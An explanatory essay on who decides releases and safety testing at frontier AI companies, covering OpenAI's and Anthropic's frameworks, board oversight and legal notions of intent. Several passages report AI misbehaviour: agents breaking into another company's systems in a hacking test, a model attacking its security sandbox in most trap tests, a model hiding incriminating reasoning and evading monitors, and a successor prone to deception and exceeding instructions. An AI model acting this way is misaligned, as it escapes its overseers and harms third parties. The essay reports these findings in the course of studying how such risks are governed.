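# Who decides on products and safety testing in frontier AI companies, and how intent is attributed to a company

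## The decisions, the people who make them and the meaning of intent

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) are the best-known examples. Before one of these companies offers a new model to the public, someone has to decide which tests to run, what counts as a worrying result and how to respond to it. Governments have begun to set rules for this work, but the companies still make most of the decisions.

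When a release causes harm, people tend to ask who decided on the release and whether the company intended the harm, or at least knew it was coming. The answers depend on each other, because evidence of a company's intent usually consists of what particular people inside it wrote, read and approved. In an organisation of thousands, it can be hard to identify those people.

### From training to release

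OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The release is a useful example because the company described several of the decisions within days of making them.

The earliest decision was whether to continue training, which OpenAI decided separately for different runs. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it isolated the training machines and expanded its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), smaller-scale work then resumed, while certain larger runs for future versions of the model waited longer. One large run restarted on 28 August, and some small experimental runs were still on hold days before Astra's release.

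The next decision is whether staff may use the model. Employees of AI companies use unreleased models on their own code, so a model can do damage before any customer has seen it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, Astra first had to pass alignment tests, which check roughly whether a model keeps to what people have authorised it to do. It then went through a period of restricted use before staff more widely could use it as a coding agent.

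Somebody must also choose the tests and decide how long they run, and whoever sets the launch date partly determines how much the testers can find. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that the model's training data might have included the answers, so they built a new test set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Some outside testers had less time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examined how far people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it did not complete its tests of the model acting as an agent, and it noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

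The company then has to decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written rules for severe risks, a model is at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and execute a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Astra being at this level. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it found that Astra did meet the threshold.

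Anthropic has the same difficulty with biology. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It treats the model as though it can. Its staff test several snapshots during training and base the final determination on the version meant for release and the trend leading up to it. A threshold decision is therefore a judgment that people make from test scores, and two careful people could reach different conclusions.

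A company whose model has crossed a threshold must decide which safeguards are enough. OpenAI's standard is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but someone still has to judge whether it is enough. Some risk remains with the safeguards in place, and someone has to accept this residual risk on the company's behalf. The company's judgment can change quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software flaws, then released one of them, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Anthropic attributed the change to its confidence in the new guardrails.

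The decision to release a model is rarely a simple yes or no. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presented Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, but the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities were to go first to a small group of testers and later to a larger group of people who defend computer systems.

The last decision is whether to withdraw a model. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) undertake to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they cannot judge its risks acceptable. Outside pressure can also prompt this decision. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, a software vendor's archive page, records that access to both models was suspended on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, following a US government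 directive on export controls.

### The people involved

A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive runs the company from day to day. Product heads turn models into products that customers pay for and are responsible for launch dates. Safety teams design the evaluations, run them and write up the findings. Individual researchers make many smaller choices that are never discussed in a meeting, such as how hard to push the model in a test, when an odd result deserves a second look and how to word the summary. Outside testers come from government institutes, research organisations and specialist firms. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house. Outsiders' findings contribute to its risk determinations and launch decisions, but outsiders don't vote on them.

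The EU Code has a template for dividing the work among such people. A committee of the board oversees the handling of severe risks. The executives who run research and product development manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and conducts risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for either. An audit function assures the board that the arrangements are adequate. The Code is voluntary, and as Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes, following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies also have their own rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, staff experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it.

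### Proposing, approving, carrying out, monitoring

The idea of keeping the risk officer away from the product is much older than AI. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) gave it its standard form in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, which divides any decision into four steps. Initiation is drawing up a proposal, ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring how well people did and rewarding them accordingly. They called initiation and implementation together "decision management", and ratification and monitoring together "decision control".

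The same people naturally propose decisions and carry them out, because they have the detailed knowledge. An engineer who understands a training run is well placed to suggest it and conduct it, and explaining everything to someone else would be slow and costly. But in a large company, shareholders, rather than the people with the knowledge, mostly bear the financial results of these decisions. A manager who could propose a project, approve it, run it and then grade it would be free to pursue projects that suited the manager and cost the shareholders money. So whoever proposes and carries out a decision should not also have the exclusive right to approve it and judge how it went. Auditors apply the same rule on a small scale when they recommend that the clerk who sends out the bills have no part in receiving the payments.

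Fama and Jensen did not think every organisation needs to separate the management of decisions from their control. In a small firm where one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge, it is efficient for them to do both, provided they also own the firm and so bear the losses from their own mistakes. Even where the functions are separated, the same executive may approve one decision and propose another.

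In an AI company, a research lead might propose a training run, a committee approve it, engineers conduct it and a safety team measure the result. Fama and Jensen's analysis fits this case imperfectly, for two reasons. First, they were concerned with protecting the people who receive a firm's profits and absorb its losses, whereas a dangerous model can injure people who own no shares in the company. A board could control its managers well on the shareholders' behalf and still approve a risk that falls on everybody else. Second, they found that corporations, large partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits all separate management from control, and inferred that this helps such organisations survive. That is a reason to take the separation seriously, but it does not show that separation makes a product safer.

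### Meant to, knew, should have known

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot. A tester reports that the chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses of common medicines after long conversations. A second tester reproduces the flaw and files another report. The company releases the chatbot on schedule, and a user who follows its advice ends up in hospital.

Criminal law has the most careful vocabulary for the states of mind that critics might attribute to the company. In the United States, much of it comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly" have no fixed meaning. The Code's drafters wanted legislatures to replace them with four defined states of mind, ranked from most to least blameworthy.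 The first is purpose, and "intent" is another word for it.

| State of mind | What it means | The chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, or intent | The person's conscious object is to bring about the result | A manager releases the chatbot in order to make users ill |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of a fact, or practically certain that a result will follow | The manager has read both reports and is practically certain that users will come to harm |
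| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The manager has read both reports, sees a real danger of injury and releases anyway to keep to the schedule |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but ought to be aware of it | The manager never opens the reports, and any careful manager would have done |

People most often confuse purpose with knowledge. LawShelf, a legal education site, illustrates the difference with a woman who puts a bomb on an aeroplane to kill two of the passengers. The explosion kills all one hundred people on board. She intended two of the deaths. She caused the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she was sure they would happen but wasn't trying to cause them.

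A claim that a company acted intentionally must therefore specify what it intended. The chatbot company certainly meant to release a product. It may have meant to release it with the flaw unrepaired, perhaps because the repair would have made the chatbot refuse too many harmless questions. It almost certainly did not mean to put anyone in hospital, and proving that it meant to release the product does not prove that it meant to cause harm. The legal wording can also mislead, because the Code defines purpose more loosely for existing circumstances than for results. New Jersey copied the definition into its own criminal code, and under New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022), a person acts "purposely" with respect to an existing circumstance if they are aware of it.

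The claim that "the company knew" needs the same care. Two of its testers knew about the flaw from the day they found it, but knowing that a flaw exists is different from being practically certain that it will injure someone. If one conversation in a million ends in an injury, the danger to any single user is tiny. Over ten million conversations, if each is independent of the rest, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. A manager who had done that calculation could be practically certain that someone would be injured without knowing who. It is debatable whether certainty about a large group should count as knowledge or is better described as recklessness about each person in it. The question is hard to avoid for products with hundreds of millions of users.

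"The company should have known" is a different kind of claim, because it can be true even if the risk never occurred to anyone there. It means that people failed to do what reasonable people would have done, such as reading the test reports before a launch. Criminal negligence under the Code requires a gross departure from that standard, while civil courts generally require only ordinary carelessness. A plan might prove intent, and an email that the manager answered might prove knowledge. To prove negligence, a critic may need only the two unread reports and a witness on how competent companies handle such reports.

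### Two disputes

So far, a "manager" has stood in for the company to keep the case simple. The case is harder without one. Suppose the two testers knew of the flaw but had no say over the launch. The product head saw a one-line summary that listed "minor issues". The chief executive approved a date, and the board heard about the launch afterwards.

Formal authority, the right to decide, can differ from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. When a chief executive approves the release of a flawed chatbot, the formal decision is theirs, but they chose from options that others had prepared, and whoever described the flaws as "minor issues" may have already determined the outcome. One view places real authority in AI companies with the chief executive, another with boards and outside overseers who can stop a release, and a third with the teams who build and test the models.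 Fama and Jensen thought that when one executive seems to dominate a company, the usual reason is that the executive is skilled at working with its controls, not that it has none.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published safety rules, found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August lists "OpenAI" as its author and reports what "we" concluded the night before, without naming anyone involved. Signatories of the EU Code must tell the EU's AI Office how they reached a decision to proceed, but their published summaries need only outline the test results and safeguards.

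The other dispute is about the word "company". The Code defines intent in terms of a conscious object, and a company has no consciousness. People who think only human beings have intentions treat "the company intended" as shorthand for what certain members intended, so if none of them had the aim, neither did the company. Others hold that an organisation can have its own aims, embodied in its rules, incentives and decision-making procedures. Suppose the chatbot company pays bonuses only for launching on time, not for fixing what testers find. The testers' reports go unread year after year, though no employee has ever wanted that. On the first view, nobody intended to ignore the testers and critics can allege carelessness at most, while on the second, the company may intend to ignore them.

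## The view that the chief executive decides

The simplest view is that the chief executive decides. Committees review models, safety staff give advice and engineers run tests, but all of them work for the chief executive, who can take their advice, reject it or replace them. On this view, the chief executive's judgment prevails when people inside the company disagree about a release, and everyone else knows this and plans around it. The view doesn't require the chief executive to read every test result.

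At OpenAI and Anthropic, the written rules largely support this view.

### Appendix B

OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level under its *Preparedness Framework*. Appendix B of the second version, dated 15 April 2025, assigns all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to deploy a model and accepts any residual risk. The framework covers only "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

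The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, advises the chief executive. Before a deployment, staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If there isn't enough evidence to judge, it can ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

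A model that has crossed a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones. All its recommendations go to the chief executive or a delegate, who can approve or reject them.

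The SAG has little independence from the person it advises. OpenAI Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, which it can choose to renew. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed, so the chief executive in effect picks the person who settles the advisers' disagreements. The SAG cannot delay a launch by failing to reach a view, because Leadership can decide without its participation. In the words of the appendix, the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive or delegate is also responsible for funding any additional safeguards.

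Changes to the framework itself follow the same process, with the SAG reviewing and making a recommendation and Leadership deciding. A chief executive who found a rule inconvenient could therefore approve a different one, although the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions and the board can reverse them.

In Fama and Jensen's terms, Appendix B lets the head of the organisation that proposes and carries out decisions ratify them. They thought this arrangement was safe mainly where the decision-maker also bears the losses, but no chief executive could bear losses on the scale of "severe harm".

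The framework does limit what the chief executive may approve. OpenAI must not release a model at the High level, one below Critical, until its safeguards meet the "sufficiently minimize" standard. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But the chief executive or a delegate makes the final judgment on whether safeguards meet these standards. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

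The SAG makes a few decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how an AI model could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. These decisions come early and attract little attention, but they affect what the chief executive later has to consider. If the SAG finds that a minor update falls outside the framework, nobody has to write the reports that a decision about residual risk would be based on.

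Appendix B also matters for intent, because a person who accepts residual risk after reading a Safeguards Report has been told about the risk in writing and could not easily claim later to have been unaware of it. This would help a critic prove the awareness that recklessness requires. The critic would still have to show that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and a favourable recommendation from the SAG would be evidence against both.

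Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, refers readers to Appendix B for details of who governs deployments. It adds that the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee severe risks for EU purposes. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, still describes the update as a plan, and Astra may already have reached that level by then. Two weeks later, the company judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under the Preparedness Framework.

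OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) A decision-maker would then see a written argument about risk much earlier than in a launch review.

### Who slowed Astra down?

Appendix B establishes who had the authority to make the final decisions about Astra, but not whose judgment determined them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow the model's development in August. The formal decision would look the same whether Altman insisted on the delay or agreed to a proposal that his safety and security staff had already worked out.

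The computing power and research time that OpenAI gave up in the slowdown are some evidence that its top leadership was involved. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, and acknowledged that the stricter security had caused great cost and delay to frontier research. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a delegate is responsible for providing such resources. A safety team could ask for that much computing power, but it probably could not take it from the research teams by itself.

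Some other decisions have to be made too quickly to involve a chief executive. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Altman may have approved this rule, but the people on call have to apply it. So even if the chief executive makes the final decision on releases, he may not decide every stoppage.

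A company's leaders can also influence decisions by reorganizing the teams that inform those decisions. According to TNW, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW said it was undisputed that senior staff within existing teams were now responsible for particular subjects.

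OpenAI had previously dissolved two other safety groups, its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Such changes can determine who writes the reports that the Safety Advisory Group reads, and whether one person sees the risks as a whole. But TNW did not attribute the 2026 reorganisation to Altman personally, and it gave a reasonable justification for placing risk analysts next to the engineers whose models they assess. The reorganisation is therefore weak evidence of what the chief executive wanted.

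A case in which the chief executive went ahead with a release against the SAG's advice would be much better evidence. OpenAI has committed to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to give the public its reasoning for the decision, but it could explain that reasoning in full without revealing that anyone had objected.

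### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the final decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Under section 3.4 of that version, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on its models, collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders, and send everything to the two decision-makers. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment, then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

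An exception applies if a major part of Anthropic's case for a risky release is that it adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. The board and the LTBT must then approve the report too. The chief executive's judgment is probably most exposed to commercial pressure in these cases, since almost any company in a race can say that its rivals would go ahead anyway.

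| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Who advises them | The SAG, whose members OpenAI Leadership appoints | Staff experts, other colleagues and usually outsiders |
| Can the chief executive go ahead alone? | Yes, even without the SAG's participation | No, the RSO must also approve |
| The board's part | It can review a decision and reverse it | It learns of the decision afterwards, but must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
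| Who changes the rules | The SAG recommends and the chief executive or delegate decides | The chief executive and RSO propose, and the board approves after consulting the LTBT |

On paper, Anthropic's chief executive has less power than OpenAI's, but how much less depends on the RSO. Anthropic describes the RSO as a designated member of staff, without specifying who designates them or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. If both must approve a release, either can presumably block it. But an RSO whom the chief executive could replace would need some courage to do so. Anthropic promises in the policy to protect employees who report breaches of it from retaliation, but makes no such promise specifically to an RSO who withholds approval.

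The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its funding, checks major contracts against it and receives complaints that colleagues have broken it. When a complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. An officer who both runs a system and judges whether the company has followed it isn't fully independent of management, even if conscientious.

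Anthropic, unusually for a company, lists its own chief executive among the people its security should be able to stop. Its policy recommends that, once AI systems can automate AI research, companies across the industry should restrict the ability of insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on internal use of powerful models. Anthropic does not commit itself to following all its industry-wide recommendations alone.

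A decision in late 2026 seems at first to be a clear case of a chief executive deciding. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The news came from an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong.

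Amodei's authorship shows that he supported the pause and was willing to defend it publicly, but not that the idea was his, since chief executives announce many decisions that other people have pressed for. Under Anthropic's rules, a release needs both approvers, so a pause could begin with either of them or with employees who persuaded them.

### What witnesses said about Altman

Testimony can reveal more than rules or announcements, because witnesses describe what people did. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs its competitor SpaceX, sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in spring 2026. Some of the evidence concerned the deployment safety board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed models before release. The board predates the Preparedness Framework, so the witnesses described an older system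 than the one in Appendix B.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had exempted a new model from the board's review. If a chief executive can bypass a review by telling colleagues that the lawyers have exempted a model, formal authority hardly matters, because the reviewers never consider the model and the chief executive doesn't have to overrule them.

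But Murati also said that the model went through review anyway, so whatever Altman told her did not determine the outcome. The episode is better evidence that a chief executive could try to influence the process than that he controlled it. It also suggests that a senior colleague could keep a review in place.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that GPT-4, the company's leading model in 2023, was released in India before the deployment safety board had reviewed it. This supports the complaint that the review did not bind the people it was meant to bind. It is weaker evidence that the chief executive decides, because the release was a test that Microsoft ran in its Bing search engine. A business partner with access to the model can bypass a review without any instruction from OpenAI's chief executive.

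Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, gave evidence on what the board had not been told. Toner had said publicly in 2024 that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about a company. They cannot question a launch they have not heard about, so a chief executive who withholds information gains power over decisions that formally belong to the board.

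Toner and McCauley had both voted to dismiss Altman and so had a reason to emphasise his failings, although this does not make their evidence false. Bret Taylor, who had become chair of the board, replied to Toner on OpenAI's behalf in 2024. He pointed to an outside review which had concluded that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. This answers the claim that the directors were acting to prevent a dangerous release, but not the claim that they were badly informed. Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose and did not require the court to settle what had happened in each safety review.

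### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside members removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chair. They publicly accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the board, but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned the same day.

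The directors had the legal power to do this, and on a strict reading of the company's rules, their decision was final on Friday afternoon. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and neither its investors nor its employees had a vote on who ran it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

Investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back, but negotiations over the weekend failed. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as the next interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

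On Monday, employees began to sign a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, and Murati. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, under a new initial board of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman did not immediately regain his seat.

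People who think the chief executive decides find this episode the most persuasive. The board used its greatest power when it fired Altman, and within five days he was coming back and most of the directors who had opposed him were leaving. A director who later considered blocking one of his decisions would have had good reason to remember this.

But Altman could not have reinstated himself. He returned because hundreds of employees were prepared to leave and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Without its researchers, OpenAI would have been worth very little, whatever its directors decided. His power came partly from support that others could have withdrawn. Many employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

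The letter shows that employees wanted Altman as chief executive, or at least preferred him to the board's alternative. But somebody could sign it and still object strongly to releasing a model before review, so it does not show that employees would have supported him in any particular decision on safety. The events of November 2023 are mainly evidence about his power to keep the job, which is different from the power to control each release.

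The law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, according to a summary of its review that OpenAI published in March 2024. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Altman acknowledged that he should have handled a disagreement with one director more carefully.

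### Chief executives who control the votes

Altman was vulnerable because he did not control the votes that chose the directors. Some founders do, usually because their shares carry ten votes each while other investors' shares carry one. If a founder owns a fraction *x* of all the shares, and all the founder's shares carry ten votes, the founder's fraction of the total vote is 10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*). This is more than half when *x* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. A founder with 13% of the shares would have about 60% of the votes.

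Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds about 60% of the votes, so if the board dismissed him, he could soon replace its members. Elon Musk is the chief executive of SpaceX and also holds a majority of its votes. Because SpaceX owns xAI, his control extends to xAI's models. Neither company's directors could dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, and expect the decision to last if he opposed it.

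Zuckerberg and Musk control the votes at their companies, but they do not necessarily approve each model personally. Meta's 2025 safety framework assigned that decision to a leadership team. Members of such a team still know that nobody in the company can overrule or remove the chief executive, and this probably affects which disagreements they think are worth having.

Google is different because its chief executive doesn't control the shareholder votes. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Sundar Pichai is the chief executive, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, the division that builds the models. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a corporate governance body decided whether a dangerous model was safe enough to deploy, and the framework didn't name Pichai or Hassabis as the decision-maker. Either man may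 have great influence over that body, but he keeps his job only as long as Alphabet's directors, and in practice its founders, want him there.

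## The view that boards and outside overseers can stop a release

A committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board can halt a release that the company's chief executive has approved. People who think oversight works cite powers like this one. They accept that chief executives make most decisions, but argue that if someone outside management can refuse a release, executives will propose only what they expect to be allowed.

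Overseers can get a company to repair flaws even if they rarely refuse a release. Suppose repairing a flaw before review would cost the company *c*, a refusal just before launch would cost it *L*, and an unrepaired flaw has a chance *p* of leading to a refusal. A company that cares only about money will repair the flaw whenever *c* is less than *pL*. With a one-in-ten chance of a refusal that would cost $200 million, it would pay for any repair cheaper than $20 million. Outsiders would then see a committee that hardly ever blocked anything, but they would see the same if *p* were close to zero because the overseers could not find the flaw or would not dare to refuse.

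### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

The Safety and Security Committee began with much less power. OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May that its board had formed the committee to make recommendations to the full board. Its members were Altman, three other directors and five senior employees, so Altman and people who worked for him held six of the nine seats.

OpenAI's board changed the safety committee after a 90-day review. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), dated 16 September, the committee would become independent and be chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman and the employees left the committee. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay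 a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but also a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that controls it became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, counts 20 commitments and has checked OpenAI's compliance with each.

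The OpenAI corporation's charter requires its directors, when they decide a question of safety or security, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the stockholders' financial interests. A director who opposed a safety delay because it would lose sales would breach the charter, although a director at most companies could give that reason. An email weighing a safety delay against revenue would therefore be much stronger evidence of wrongdoing at OpenAI than at an ordinary company.

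Other commitments protect the committee. It remains part of the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release or require the corporation to reduce a risk. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe all the corporation's board meetings. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors.

Kolter said at the time that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The agreements probably made those powers harder to take away, since OpenAI had now promised two state governments that it would keep them.

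### Kolter's testimony

Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, on 12 May 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, he also said that nobody had pushed back.

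Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that oversight at OpenAI affects releases, because he gave it under oath and described powers that the committee had used. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. A committee can hold up a launch without refusing anything if it will not finish its review until it has seen a particular test result. The Safety Advisory Group cannot do this, because its members answer to the chief executive, who can decide without waiting for the group.

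However, Kolter chairs the committee and so has a reason to present it as effective. The quoted testimony also leaves out which models were delayed, for how long and why. A two-month delay to OpenAI's leading model would have cost the company far more than a two-day delay to a minor update.

### Astra and the model after it

Astra was an obvious occasion for the committee to use its powers. In early August 2026, OpenAI paused some of the work on the model because its hacking ability might be at the Critical level. Later that month, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and that safety and alignment work would move first. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating and cleared the model, which it released two days later.

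A cautious committee could reasonably have approved Astra or asked for more time, given its test results. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and set traps to find out whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

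It is not publicly known whether the committee pressed for the delay or heard about the safeguards at a briefing once the work was done. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, wrote that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's. Yet OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced the pause, the clearance or the release.

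Paul Christiano, who is unusually worried about AI, joined the committee six days after Astra's release. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, at OpenAI, and left the company in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. A company that wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to choose him, but he joined too late to affect Astra's release and is only one of several members.

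On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task. OpenAI cancelled a major product the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

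The cancellation shows that OpenAI can stop a release at a late stage, even at a real loss. It is weaker evidence that overseers can stop one, because an employee gave the public explanation. Kolter's committee may have insisted, or Jain's team may have persuaded Altman without its help. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praised the decision, which he described as seemingly unilateral, but objected that OpenAI was the one to make it. He argued that every frontier company has a financial incentive to have the best model on the market, and that competitors might use the delay to get ahead. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

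### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main outside overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, works mostly through the board. Anthropic gave the Trust a special class of shares with the right to elect some of the company's directors, and that number was to grow over time to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. A majority elected by the Trust could replace the chief executive, so the Trust has indirect power over every release.

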